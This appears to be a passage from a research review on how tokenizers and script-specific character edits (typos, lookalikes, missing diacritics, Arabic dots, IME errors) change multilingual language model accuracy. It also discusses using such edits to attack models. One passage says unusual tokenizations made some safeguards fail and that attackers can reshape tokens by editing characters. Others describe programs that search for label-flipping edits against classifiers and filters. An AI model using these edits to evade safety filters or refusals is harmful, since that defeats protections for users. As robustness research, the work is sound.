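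In the four-merge example, the edit replaces the English word's only token with four unrelated ones, while eleven of the Hindi word's twelve tokens stay the same. The Odia row follows from Shravan's finding that Tekken has no tokens for the Odia script, so each letter takes three tokens.

A small edit can also change token boundaries elsewhere in the text. *TokSuite* gives the example of the Turkish phrase *gün sayısı* ("number of days"). When the space is removed, Llama 3.2's tokenizer splits the phrase into *gü*, *ns*, *ay* and *ısı*. The last two are the Turkish words for "month" and "heat", so the model receives two plausible but irrelevant words and two fragments. Chinese is written without spaces between words. Wang and colleagues (2025), cited in *TokSuite*, built sentences in which neighbouring pieces of text combine into an unintended token. They found that leading models performed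 worse on these sentences, particularly in Chinese.

### Which scripts fall back to bytes

Token fertility is the average number of tokens a tokenizer uses per word. On a standard set of parallel sentences, Shravan found that Llama 3.1's tokenizer uses 1.24 tokens per English word and 16.78 per Odia word. Tekken uses 18.18 per Odia word, while the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which has a vocabulary of about 200,000, uses 6.79.

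Odia is an extreme case, so generalizing from it to related scripts is risky. Shravan puts Llama 3.1 in the byte-fallback group for most Indian scripts, at three or more tokens per character. But in *5-DIALECTS-BN*, Jawad, Jim and colleagues (2026) measured only 1.250 tokens per character on Bangla text with Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.395 with Gemma-4-4B. Gemma fits about two and a half Bangla characters into each token, so editing one character may well break up a multi-character token, as in the English example.

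Splitting depends on how a tokenizer divides text into chunks before merging, as well as on rarity in the training text. Land and Arnett (2025), in *BPE Stays on SCRIPT*, trained tokenizers on the same multilingual text with two different chunking rules. The rule from GPT-4's tokenizer, which cuts Hindi words at their combining marks, produced 0.51 tokens per character in Hindi, while the rule from GPT-4o's tokenizer produced 0.32. English stayed at about 0.215 under both, so a developer who looked only at English would have seen no reason to prefer either rule.

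### Tokens that hold part of a character

Byte-level merging can also join a whole character to a piece of the next one. Thai is especially prone to this because every Thai character starts with one of two byte pairs, E0 B8 or E0 B9.

The common Thai prefix การ has three characters. If the tokenizer has learned a token for า plus the bytes E0 B8, it splits the prefix into three pieces: ก, า with the first two bytes of ร, and the last byte of ร. Replacing ร with น changes only that last byte. Deleting ร also changes the middle token, even though the letter า stays the same.

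Land and Arnett trained a Thai tokenizer with 64,000 tokens, using byte-level merging and GPT-4o's chunking rule. About two-thirds of its vocabulary, 42,831 tokens, mixed full and partial characters. The number grew so large because a few early merges joined common characters with the bytes E0 B8, and later merges built on those mixed tokens. Thai was an outlier, as the average across the study's twelve languages was 5,193 mixed tokens, or about 1,770 without Thai. GPT-4o's own multilingual tokenizer has 874.

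The remedy is to restrict merging. Bytes may merge within a single character, from left to right, and complete characters may merge with each other, but a complete character may not merge with part of another. This reduced the average number of mixed tokens from 5,193 to 183 and slightly improved compression, from 0.282 to 0.280 tokens per character.

Land and Arnett also propose replacing bytes with their SCRIPT encoding, which starts from two tokens per character, one for its script and general type and one for its position within that group. Combined with the merging restriction, it leaves no mixed tokens. Before any merges, changing one Hindi letter to another would usually alter only the second token, while swapping a Latin *a* for a Cyrillic *а* would alter the first. That might make lookalikes easier for a model to detect, but we can't tell from this study because it measured compression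 and trained no language models.

### Tokens the model has hardly seen

Some tokens are in a model's vocabulary but almost never appear in its training text. The model has learned little about them and may respond to them with nonsense. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, looked for such tokens using the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. In many models, training gradually shrinks the input embedding of a token that never appears, so tokens with unusually small embeddings are candidates. They then prompted the model to repeat each candidate and counted the token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1%.

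Under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The examples come from many scripts:

- Gemma had a Devanagari token that runs together the words for "Hindi" and "shopping".
- Llama 3 had Cyrillic, Korean and Japanese fragments.
- Qwen had archaic Chinese characters and Korean syllable blocks that normal text never uses.
- GPT-4o had phrases that apparently came from Chinese advertisements.

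Many others were Latin-script usernames and scraps of computer code. Land and Bartolo give no totals by script, so their results can't show which script has the most. Their search also can't automatically build test prompts for tokens containing partial characters, so it leaves them out, which matters most for scripts like Thai.

An ordinary edit can produce an under-trained token. Byte-pair encoding keeps the intermediate pieces from its merges, even when they hardly ever occur alone. One under-trained token in Rakuten 7B, a Japanese model, is 稲田大学, which is 早稲田大学 ("Waseda University") without its first character. Deleting that character could therefore turn a famous name into a token that rarely appeared in the model's training data, while most Japanese readers would still recognize the name.

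The models in that study are from 2024 or earlier, so the specific tokens it covers are mainly of historical interest. But the main cause identified in the study, training the tokenizer and the model on different text, can recur with any new model.

### Two opposite predictions

Heavily split scripts aren't necessarily easier to attack, but they could be. A model may learn less about a word split into a dozen bytes than about a word encoded as one token. If its representation of the clean word is already weak, a small edit may be enough to lose the meaning.

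The table of edits suggests that one edit does more damage when a word is a single token than when it is split into many. Editing a single-token word removes its only token. If the word is twelve byte tokens, eleven may remain unchanged, and the model might recover the word from those.

Both effects could occur at once, and their balance could differ by model. A model trained on many words split into bytes might benefit from the tokens that survive the edit, while one trained on little text in the language would have little knowledge of the word to recover.

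Reasonable evidence supports the first half of the fragility argument, that splitting makes clean text harder to model. Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, cites an experiment by Lesci and colleagues in which giving a string its own token, rather than splitting it in two, raised the probability a model assigned to it by up to 17 times. Meister also trained models of 1.27 billion parameters that differed only in their tokenizers and compared how well 29 of them predicted text in 31 languages. Models tended to do worse when the tokenizer split more characters across tokens (correlation 0.54) or produced more tokens that crossed character boundaries (0.47).

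Fertility itself was a poor predictor, with a correlation of 0.22 that was not statistically significant. When Meister used all 215 languages in the test set, most of which were absent from training, the correlation became −0.57, so heavier splitting was associated with better predictions. Some of these correlations may be due to the choice of training algorithm. None of them involves edited text, so they don't test the second half of the argument, that an edit does more damage to a word the model has learned less well.

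### The Bangla dialect study

Jawad and colleagues come closer to linking tokens with errors. They collected 6,000 sentences in five regional dialects of Bangla, each in Bangla script and in romanized form, and tested how well models translated them into English. The table shows results for four open models after fine-tuning on 160 examples per dialect. COMET is an automatic score for translation quality, and higher is better.

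| Model | Tokens per character, Bangla script | Tokens per character, Latin script | COMET, Bangla script | COMET, Latin script | Regression slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-4B | 0.395 | 0.363 | 87.1 | 62.2 | 7.9 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 1.065 | 0.398 | 87.7 | 59.4 | 37.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.145 | 0.424 | 90.0 | 64.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.250 | 0.397 | 88.9 | 62.1 | 60.9 |

For each sentence, the regression compares two numbers. One is the script gap, the COMET score in Bangla script minus the score in Latin script. The other is token inflation, the number of tokens in the romanized version divided by the number in the original. The fitted line is:

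*script gap = constant + slope × token inflation*

Given Llama's slope of 60.9, a sentence with an inflation of 0.4 would have a gap about 6 points larger than one with an inflation of 0.3. For Gemma, the same difference in inflation adds only 0.8 points. All four slopes are positive and statistically significant, so romanization tends to do more harm where it saves fewer tokens.

Jawad and colleagues take this as a sign that damaged spellings break into unusual pieces, but there is another possible explanation. Inflation is also high when the original Bangla sentence needs few tokens, perhaps because its words are common. The model would translate such a sentence well in Bangla script, which by itself would widen the gap.

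Comparing the models also gives little support to the idea that splitting causes the damage. Llama uses more than three times as many tokens per Bangla character as Gemma, yet it translates the Bangla script slightly better. The script gap is between 25 and 28 points for all four models, despite their different token counts. The models also differ in size and training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting.

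The study doesn't test attacks, and romanization replaces every letter rather than one or two. Its nearest equivalent is a check in which a program converted the romanized text back into Bangla script. Romanization had merged some distinct sounds, so the result contained errors amounting to 14% to 21% of the characters. Without fine-tuning, Gemini 3 Flash's chrF++ translation score fell from 62.1 on the original text to 55.6 on the damaged text, a relative drop of 11%. Mistral-7B's fell from 29.4 to 22.5, or 23%. So character errors in Bangla script do lower translation scores, but the study has no English comparison and no way to isolate the tokenizer's effect.

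Some of the other figures need rechecking because they show identical drops across models, which would be rare in independent measurements. After fine-tuning, romanization lowers BLEU by exactly 12.0 points for all four models. In a separate test with examples in the prompt, romanization lowers the score for telling opinions from facts by exactly 2.0 points for all seven models.

### Same model, different tokenizer

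*TokSuite* is a better test because its fourteen models, each with about a billion parameters, share an architecture and training recipe but use different tokenizers. Native speakers wrote the edited questions in English, Italian, Turkish, Farsi and Chinese, which cover three scripts.

Heavy splitting does not seem to make text more fragile. ByT5 and TokenMonster average 5.8 and 4.4 tokens per word across the five languages, and both had a relative drop in score of 18% on noisy text outside English, a category that includes typing and scanning errors. XGLM and mBERT, which use only about 1.5 tokens per word, dropped by 22%. After allowing for the 25% that a model would score by guessing, the drops are roughly 27% and 31%, so the order stays the same.

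That pattern is weak, though it seems to support the opposite prediction. BLOOM's tokenizer also uses fewer than two tokens per word, and its drop was 18% as well, while Gemma 2's and Aya's drops were 25%. Overall, *TokSuite* found no significant correlation between fertility and performance on its benchmark. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026), which scores the same models on other benchmarks, has a similar conclusion in its title.

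In Farsi, fertility (the number of tokens per word) seems to explain little about robustness. TokenMonster and ByT5 both use about 7.7 tokens per Farsi word, but zero-width characters lowered TokenMonster's score by 18% and ByT5's by 32%. That difference amounts to only about six answers, however, because each kind of edit was tested on about 50 Farsi questions.

TokenMonster had the smallest average drop of the fourteen models, 17% compared with an overall average of 24%, even though its vocabulary came entirely from English text. *TokSuite* suggests that consistency may be the reason. Many tokenizers use different tokens for *hello* with and without a space before it, whereas TokenMonster treats them alike. But TokenMonster also had the lowest scores on clean questions.

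Preprocessing the text before tokenization can matter more than the tokenizer's vocabulary. Bold, circled and other styled letters lowered English scores by 53% on average, but by only 11% for XGLM, which first applies NFKC Unicode normalization. mBERT normalizes or removes zero-width characters, and its score fell by 9% on the Farsi questions that contained them, the smallest drop of any model.

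### Models that read bytes

A model that reads bytes has no learned merges for an edit to disrupt, so it should in principle handle misspellings better. Results from the ByT5 version in *TokSuite* partly support this.

| Edit | ByT5 | Average of all fourteen |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar errors, English | 4% | 11% |
| Spelling and grammar errors, other languages | 6% | 8% |
| Noise, English | 14% | 15% |
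| Noise, other languages | 18% | 21% |
| Lookalikes, English | 6% | 11% |
| Zero-width characters, Chinese | 11% gain | 1% gain |
| Zero-width characters, Farsi | 32% | 24% |
| Styled letters, English | 53% | 53% |

Reading bytes gives a modest advantage that depends on the edit and the language. It helped with ordinary mistakes and lookalike characters but made no difference with styled letters. In Farsi, invisible characters did more damage than average, perhaps because each one adds three tokens in the middle of a word.

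ByT5 was also at a disadvantage in training. Every model had the same budget of about 100 billion tokens, and ByT5 uses one token per byte, so it was trained on 100 gigabytes of text while XGLM was trained on 477. When the researchers trained four of the models on equal amounts of text, the robustness patterns held. They also trained models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters with Llama's tokenizer. The average drops were 26%, 26% and 22%, so a larger model helped only a little.

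*TokSuite* leaves out newer designs that learn to group bytes as they process text, because their tokenization can't be separated from the rest of the model. Its ByT5 results therefore may not apply to these designs.

All these scores come from questions with known answers, so they don't show whether splitting helps an edit get past a refusal. Tokens may matter there too. *TokSuite* cites work by Geh and colleagues (2025), who gave models unchanged text divided into tokens in unusual ways. The models still understood the text, but some of their safeguards failed. An attacker who can only type text can't choose the divisions directly, but can change them by editing characters.

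The *TokSuite* models are public, so anyone could run a more direct test by counting how many of the original tokens survive in each edited question and checking whether the answer changes. If answers change more often when fewer tokens survive, even among words that started with the same number of tokens, that would support the idea that surviving tokens limit the damage. Averages for whole tokenizers can't show this, because tokenizers also differ in vocabulary, normalization and chunking rules.

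## Typing errors compared across languages

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of one kind of edit across scripts in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*. They tested eighteen open models in twelve languages, using typing errors that imitate slips on each language's own keyboard. The languages use ten scripts, although the paper gives the number as seven. The models either translated sentences or answered questions with known answers, so the results measure task performance, not refusals.

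### How MulTypo makes an error

A program called MulTypo generates the errors. The user sets an error rate, and at 10% a text of 50 words gets five errors. For each error, the program makes three random choices.

1. It picks a word, with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length. A nine-letter word is therefore 1.5 times as likely to be picked as a four-letter one. Each error halves the word's chance of getting another.
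2. It picks a position. The first letter is never chosen, and the weight rises steadily from 0.1 for the second letter to 0.2 for the last. In a six-letter word, the last letter has a 27% chance and the second 13%.
3. It picks a type of error. Replacing a letter, deleting one and swapping two neighbours each have a 28.25% chance, and inserting a letter has 15.25%.

Replacements and insertions use the key immediately to the left or right of the correct one. The program swaps only letters typed with different hands, because people often make this error when one hand types ahead of the other. It also skips numbers, whether written as digits or words, since changing one could change the right answer to a maths question.

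Setting the error rate per word makes a test milder in some languages than in others. Arabic joins "and", "with" and "the" to the following noun, so "and with the book" is the single word وبالكتاب. At the same rate per word, an Arabic text will usually get fewer errors than its English translation.

Liu and colleagues tested whether MulTypo's errors looked human by showing 30 sentences to at least 15 people per language. Half the sentences had MulTypo errors, and half had errors from a simpler program that did not account for the keyboard. English readers judged an average of 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the 15 from the simpler program. Readers of French, German, Greek, Hindi and Russian also found MulTypo's errors significantly more natural.

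The check failed for Arabic, where readers accepted 6.0 MulTypo sentences and 6.6 of the others. Arabic was also the only one of the twelve languages with no significant difference when the model Gemini 2.5 Flash acted as judge. Liu and colleagues kept Arabic in the study but advise caution about the Arabic results. The human ratings are also imperfect, because about a third of the French and Hindi raters had only a basic command of the language.

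### Results at one error per ten words

Liu and colleagues tested models with 1 to 13 billion parameters from three families, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2. They used clean text and text with error rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. The 10% results matter most, because readers found the text less natural as the error rate rose.

The table gives the relative drop at 10% for the eight languages with at least three of the study's five datasets. The datasets cover logical inference, reading comprehension, general knowledge, maths word problems and translation.

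| Language | Script | Datasets | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 5 | 2.0% gain | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| German | Latin | 5 | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| French | Latin | 5 | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Greek | Greek | 3 | 0.2% gain | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 4 | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Arabic | Arabic | 5 | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 5 | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
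| Bengali | Bengali | 4 | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

The largest drop was in Qwen's Bengali score, which fell from 38.3 to 31.6, a loss of 6.7 points or 17.5%. Its English score fell from 62.3 to 58.8, a loss of 3.5 points or 5.6%. The Bengali loss was about twice the English loss in points and about three times as large in relative terms.

Liu and colleagues conclude that models cope better with typing errors in languages that have plenty of training text and a familiar script, such as Latin. The table partly supports this, but several rows don't fit the pattern.

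Greek has its own alphabet, yet its drops are about as small as those for German and French. This is weaker counter-evidence than it looks, because the Greek test has no maths questions, and typing errors do much more damage in maths than in inference. Suppose errors lower the maths score from 40 to 32 in every language, and each of the other scores from 60 to 58.8. The average score would fall by 2% in a language with three datasets and no maths, but by 5.3% in a language that also had maths, even though errors had the same effect on each dataset in both languages. The difference in datasets probably also exaggerates the Bengali drop, because Bengali has maths but lacks the inference dataset, where errors do the least damage.

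Russian has plenty of training text, and Gemma's clean score was higher in Russian (57.3) than in any of the other seven languages. Typing errors still lowered Gemma's score most in Russian, so poor proficiency in Russian can't be the reason. Cyrillic isn't a sufficient explanation either, because Qwen's score fell less in Russian than in English.

OLMo's small drop in Bengali is also misleading because its score on clean text was only 20.3, not far above chance. If guessing yields 25% on the two multiple-choice datasets and nothing on the other two, the average chance score is 12.5. By that measure, OLMo lost about 15% of its above-chance score in Bengali, compared with about 4% in English.

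The fairest comparison uses the five languages that have all five datasets. Performance fell more in Hindi than in English, German and French in every model family, which is decent evidence that typing errors do more harm in Hindi. In Arabic, the drop was clearly larger only with Gemma, and the Arabic errors failed the naturalness check. English, German and French also have far more training text than Hindi. The study includes no Latin-script language with little training text, such as Swahili, so it can't separate the effect of the script from that of the amount of training text.

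Small differences in the table are probably noise. Gemma's English score rose by 1.1 points when the text contained errors, though typing errors are unlikely to help a model. The maths dataset also has only 250 questions per language.

The translation test's content is better matched because it uses the same sentences in all twelve languages. Models' scores generally fell less when translating from English than into it. Since the errors were always in the source text, this again suggests that errors in English do less harm. The gap was typically noticeable for Armenian and Georgian. However, the two directions produce text in different languages, so their scores may not be equivalent.

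### Harder questions and larger models

Liu and colleagues later added problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. They tested three Qwen3 models in English, German, French, Russian and Bengali. Accuracy generally fell as typing errors became more frequent, but it fell less in the Latin-script languages than in Russian and especially Bengali. This partly conflicts with the main test, where Qwen did well in Russian. With 60 problems per language, a single answer changes accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, so the ranking of languages is only suggestive.

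Larger models' scores usually dropped less. At the 10% rate, the relative drop for Gemma was 9.9% in the smallest model and 3.7% in the largest, and for OLMo it was 9.5% and 4.3%. Qwen showed no such trend, with drops of 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7%. Additional training to follow instructions raised scores, but neither that training nor more worked examples in the prompt made models more robust.

*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extends the range to 32 billion parameters with tests on French text. It replaced letters with their neighbours on AZERTY, the standard French keyboard. Errors in 10% of words lowered the scores of six Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models by 0.89 to 4.02 percentage points. Leaving out accents or apostrophes did less harm. Across all three kinds of edit at their stronger setting, Qwen3 lost 1.8 points with 8 billion parameters and 0.7 with 32 billion. Gemma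 3 lost 1.3 points with 4 billion and 0.6 with 27 billion.

Yu and colleagues also found that most of the correct answers that became wrong were ones the model had rated only slightly more likely than another option. This could explain part of the gap between languages. The difference in likelihood between a model's top two options is probably smaller in Bengali than in English, so the same error would change more of its correct answers, even if the Bengali script itself played no part.

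### Errors from Wikipedia edits

Testers can collect errors that people have made instead of simulating a keyboard. In *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) compared successive versions of Wikipedia articles to find pairs of words that differed by one edit, ranging from 3,300 pairs for Hindi to 15,000 for German. They then put the misspelled words into test sentences.

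On logical inference, their results are nearly the reverse of MulTypo's. English lost the most on all nine models (tied with German on one), and Hindi lost the least on five of the eight models tested in Hindi. But the English test also had errors in more of its words, 14% compared with 9% in the Hindi test.

The average loss across those eight models was 8.3 points in English and 4.0 in Hindi. Dividing by the share of words with errors gives a loss of 0.59 points for each 1% of words with errors in English and 0.44 in Hindi. This assumes that losses rise in proportion to the number of errors, which is only roughly true. Still, the unequal error rates seem to explain much of the gap, but not all of it.

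The Turkish results make it even less likely that script alone explains the differences. Turkish uses Latin letters and had the highest share of errors, at 15%, but it lost only about half as much performance as English.

Small edits in the Wikipedia pairs aren't always spelling corrections. In one German test sentence, *hören* ("hear") became *hörten* ("heard"), a different word that could change the right answer.

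Liu and colleagues compared the Wikipedia errors with those from MulTypo and from the program that ignores the keyboard. They tested Gemma 3 4B in English, German, French and Hindi, and the table shows its maths scores.

| Share of words | Random errors | Wikipedia errors | MulTypo errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| 40% | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
| 70% | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |

MulTypo did the least damage in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and error rate, although the paper describes its effect as generally falling between the other two. Liu and colleagues suggest that models cope better with human-like errors because they saw similar ones in training, but that doesn't explain why the Wikipedia errors, which people actually made, usually did more damage than the simulated ones. The changes of meaning in the Wikipedia pairs may explain this better.

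The choice of error generator can therefore matter more than the language. A tester who used Wikipedia errors in one language and keyboard errors in another could easily mistake the effect of the generator for an effect of the script.

### Languages typed through conversion software

MulTypo leaves out Chinese because Chinese keyboards don't have a key for each character. Most people type a word's pronunciation in pinyin, the standard Latin spelling of Mandarin. The software then lists characters with that pronunciation, as *Sub-Character Tokenization for Chinese Pretrained Language Models* (2021) explains, and the typist picks from the list. The typist can press a wrong key or pick the wrong characters, and neither mistake looks like a swapped or missing letter.

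*READIN* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) recorded such mistakes by having people retype Chinese test sentences. Three people, each using different software, typed every sentence at about 40 characters a minute without correcting anything. In a sample of 240 sentences, 56% of the errors came from picking the wrong word and 44% from typing the wrong pinyin.

Random substitutes are a poor imitation of these errors. When two readers compared the typed errors with characters replaced at random by others of the same pronunciation, they found the typed ones more plausible 87.5% of the time. One reason is that people usually get a whole word wrong, while the random program often changed one character inside a word. (People also respell Chinese words deliberately to avoid filters, which is a different kind of edit.)

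Japanese typing also involves a conversion step. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) imitates this step by changing a word's Latin spelling and converting the result back to Japanese. Korean keyboards have keys for individual letters, and software combines the letters into blocks. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Lee and Lee, 2026) introduces errors in these letters.

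The table gives examples from these studies. It also includes an example from *A Training-free LLM-based Approach to General Chinese Character Error Correction* (2025), where two characters become one.

| Language | Intended text | Mistake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 감기 ("a cold") | Last letter of the first block left out | 가기 ("going") |
| Japanese | 参加 ("participation") | *sanak* typed for *sanka* | 三亜k (nonsense) |
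| Japanese | 参加 ("participation") | Right keys, wrong word picked | 酸化 ("oxidation") |
| Chinese | 里程 ("mileage") | Right keys, wrong word picked | 历程 ("course") |
| Chinese | 要尽力 ("must try hard") | Abbreviation *yjl* typed, wrong word picked | 药剂量 ("drug dose") |
| Chinese | 曲安 (*qu an*) | Two syllables run together | 圈 (*quan*, "circle") |

In the Japanese study, eleven models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters answered 384 multiple-choice questions. Average accuracy was 60.9% on clean text. Swapping two keystrokes lowered it by 4.7 points (a relative drop of 8%), and replacing one keystroke lowered it by 6.7 points (11%). Picking a wrong word with the same pronunciation lowered it by only 0.4 points, or one to two questions.

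That result is surprising, since 酸化 has nothing to do with participation. The rest of the question and the unchanged answer options probably gave the models enough context to recover the meaning. A wrong word might do more harm in a short instruction with no options.

Two other errors, typing English words in Japanese mode and using full-width letters and digits, did not change the average. Both affect only Latin letters or digits, which many Japanese questions don't contain, so the result is weak evidence that models can handle these errors.

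The Korean study used 35,030 exam questions and put errors in 5% to 25% of syllable blocks. At the highest rate, accuracy fell by up to 10 points for EXAONE 7.8B, a Korean-English model, and by up to 7 for Qwen3 4B. Removing spaces made almost no difference. Lee and Lee found the same pattern in two much larger models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B, so the problem persists at larger scale. They didn't compare Korean with another language, so their results can't show whether large models have closed the gap between scripts.

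Lee and Lee also compared their error types with 729,755 real Korean input errors and found that the types covered 96.2% of them. Of the keyboard errors, 43.5% involved a missing space, which hardly affected the models, and only 3.9% involved swapped letters. Everyday typing errors therefore probably reduce accuracy by less than the headline figure of 10 points.

Spelling correction is less dependable in Korean than in French. In the French study, a standard spelling checker recovered 0.21 to 0.92 points for every model at the stronger setting. A Korean correction program fixed some simple errors but missed others that had produced real syllables. It turned one badly damaged question about "accounting information" into a fluent question about "information".

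### A fairer model of typing errors

A fair error model would introduce each mistake where typists make it. For Chinese and Japanese, it would change a keystroke or pick a wrong word from the typing software's list, then keep whatever the software produced. For Korean, it would reorder the letters and let the software reassemble them. Lee and Lee's program can turn 감 into the three loose letters ㄱㅁㅏ, but a real keyboard would join the last two and show ㄱ마.

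The mix of mistakes should come from recordings of people typing in each language, on phones as well as computers. MulTypo covers only physical keyboards, and phones have different layouts and correct some errors automatically. The error rate also needs a common unit, and errors per keystroke would suit all these languages better than errors per word, because some scripts don't separate words.

Testing each language at the same keystroke error rate would show what ordinary users experience, but comparing deliberate attacks would still require equally legible texts across languages.

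Collecting real errors can be inexpensive. Si and colleagues spent about 30,000 yuan to have people type 10,518 test items three times and read them aloud three times for a separate speech recognition test. A few hundred prompts per script would cost far less, though typists of less widely used languages may be harder to find.

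## Edits that only some writing systems allow

A Polish writer can leave the tail off an ą, an Arabic writer can add marks for the vowels, and a Chinese writer can break one character into two. English spelling allows few such edits. Researchers have mostly tried them on classification tasks, such as deciding whether a post is abusive. The results are therefore direct evidence about filters, but only indirect evidence about whether a chatbot would answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

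### Polish letters without their marks

Polish has nine letters with added marks, such as ą, ł and ż, and people in a hurry often type the plain letter instead. Context usually shows which word the writer meant, even when dropping the mark produces a different word, as when *kąt* ("angle") becomes *kat* ("executioner").

*Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn, 2025) tests this edit and nine others on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Bielik, which specializes in Polish. The method takes little compute because a much smaller model plans the edits.

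1. A small Polish classifier learns the task, for example spotting unfair clauses in contracts.
2. SHAP, a standard technique, estimates how much each word contributed to the classifier's answer.
3. A program edits the words that contributed most.
4. The large model labels the edited text.

An attack succeeds if it turns a right label into a wrong one, so the figures below are task success rates.

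| Edit | Llama, contract clauses | Llama, product and university reviews | Mistral, product and university reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks dropped | 21.9% | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| Spelling mistakes that keep the sound | 24.1% | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 32.5% | 11.8% | 6.1% |
| Keyboard errors | 33.3% | 13.7% | 7.5% |
| Character-recognition errors | 33.4% | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Accuracy on clean text | 45% | 67% | 66% |

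The contract figures are the least trustworthy, though they look the most alarming. Llama labelled only 45% of the clean clauses correctly in a task with two labels, where random guessing would average 50%. Its correct answers may have been largely luck, and almost any change to the text could have flipped them.

The ranking of the edits is more reliable than the percentages. Dropping the marks had the lowest success rate in all fifteen combinations of model and dataset. Spelling mistakes that keep the sound, such as confusing *morze* ("sea") with *może* ("maybe"), were also weak. The two edits most specific to Polish therefore did much less damage than slips possible in any alphabet.

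Dropping the marks from Polish text did less harm than keyboard errors, likely in part because the models' training data included plenty of Polish typed without marks. Dropping marks also changes fewer words, because a word such as *klient* ("customer") has none to drop, while a keyboard error always changes something. A fairer comparison would count only the words that each edit changed. In French typing tests, leaving out accents also did less harm than hitting neighbouring keys. The result could easily be different in Yoruba, where the marks distinguish many more words.

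### Arabic dots and vowel marks

Fifteen of the 28 Arabic letters have dots, and often only the dots distinguish one letter from another. In the middle of a word, the letters for *b*, *t*, *th*, *n* and *y* have the same basic shape. The optional vowel marks are separate from these dots.

In Unicode, each Arabic vowel mark has its own code point, so a program can delete them all and leave ordinary Arabic spelling. Dots are encoded as part of the letter, so changing them replaces one letter with another. To undo that, a program would have to work out from context which letter the writer meant.

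Arabic readers can read text without its dots fairly well. The oldest Arabic manuscripts have few or no dots, and *Supporting Undotted Arabic with Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) describes removing the dots as a natural way to fool a model while keeping the text readable to people. A wrong dot probably confuses readers more than a missing one, because it indicates a different letter.

In *Character-level Adversarial Examples in Arabic*, Alshemali and Kalita grouped letters that learners of Arabic often confuse, most of which differ only in their dots. Their program finds the word that most affects a classifier's answer, tries replacing its letters with lookalikes, and keeps the most damaging replacement. In one book review, changing the ت in ممتع ("enjoyable") to ي changed the predicted rating from positive to negative.

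| Model | Task | Clean accuracy | One letter changed | Two letters changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM | Book reviews | 80.0% | 54.5% | 50.0% |
| CNN | Book reviews | 82.0% | 61.1% | 56.4% |
| BERT | News topics | 90.0% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| XLNet | News topics | 92.1% | 75.0% | 72.5% |

It is surprising that editing one letter in one word could lower BERT's score by 22.5 points, since the news articles average 275 words. The experiment is worth repeating on a current model.

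Alshemali and Kalita believe that most readers would understand the edited texts, and cite research on reading scrambled words as support. That research may be a poor guide to Arabic, since Velan and Frost's bilingual readers coped with swapped letters in English but struggled with them in Hebrew. However, the program discarded any substitute that made another real Arabic word, which removes the most confusing cases.

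A newer study, *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (2026), attacked several BERT-type models by inserting vowel marks, swapping letters and substituting letters that sound alike. The vowel-mark attack on mBERT, a multilingual model, changed only about 10% of the text on average. Substituting similar-sounding letters lowered the accuracy of CAMeLBERT, an Arabic model, by 31%, the largest drop from that edit. MARBERT held up better against swapped letters, which the study attributes to the noisy text in its training data.

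The vowel-mark result matters for ordinary users too, because children's books and the Quran print the marks in full. A service can remove the marks before classifying a text, though this occasionally erases the distinction between two words. It has no equally simple protection against changed dots. These experiments all used classifiers rather than chat models, so they don't measure how well a current assistant reads Arabic with the wrong dots.

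### Similar sounds and shapes in Indic scripts

Many Indic scripts have separate letters for sounds that foreigners, and sometimes native speakers, find hard to tell apart. Hindi has separate letters for *k* and *kh* (a *k* with a puff of air), and its vowel signs come in short and long pairs. A reader who sees the wrong letter or vowel sign from a pair can still recognize the word by saying it aloud. Some letters also look alike, such as Devanagari घ (*gha*) and ध (*dha*). In Gujarati, the letter ર (*ra*) looks almost exactly like ૨, the digit two.

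*Are Language Models Agnostic to Linguistically Grounded Perturbations?* (Ghosh, Dabre and Bhattacharyya, 2024) tests both kinds of confusion in twelve languages and nine scripts, and compares them with random substitutions that replace a consonant with any other consonant, or a vowel with any other vowel. The program goes through the words in a sentence from most to least important, changing one character in each, until the model's label changes. The table shows average accuracy on a sentiment task for four small models.

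| Model | Clean text | Similar look | Similar sound | Random letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndicBERT v2 | 93.7% | 46.2% | 27.6% | 19.4% |
| MuRIL | 85.5% | 23.4% | 18.9% | 10.1% |
| XLM-R | 81.4% | 37.3% | 23.7% | 17.6% |
| mBERT | 63.6% | 20.8% | 15.0% | 8.2% |

(Accuracy can fall far below the level of guessing because the program keeps searching for an edit that makes the model wrong.)

Random letters did the most damage, but they also gave the attack more chances to succeed. Each letter has only a few others that sound or look similar, whereas a random edit can use any letter in the set. Against IndicBERT, the program queried the model about 44 times per sentence with random letters, 39 times with similar-sounding letters and 29 times with similar-looking ones.

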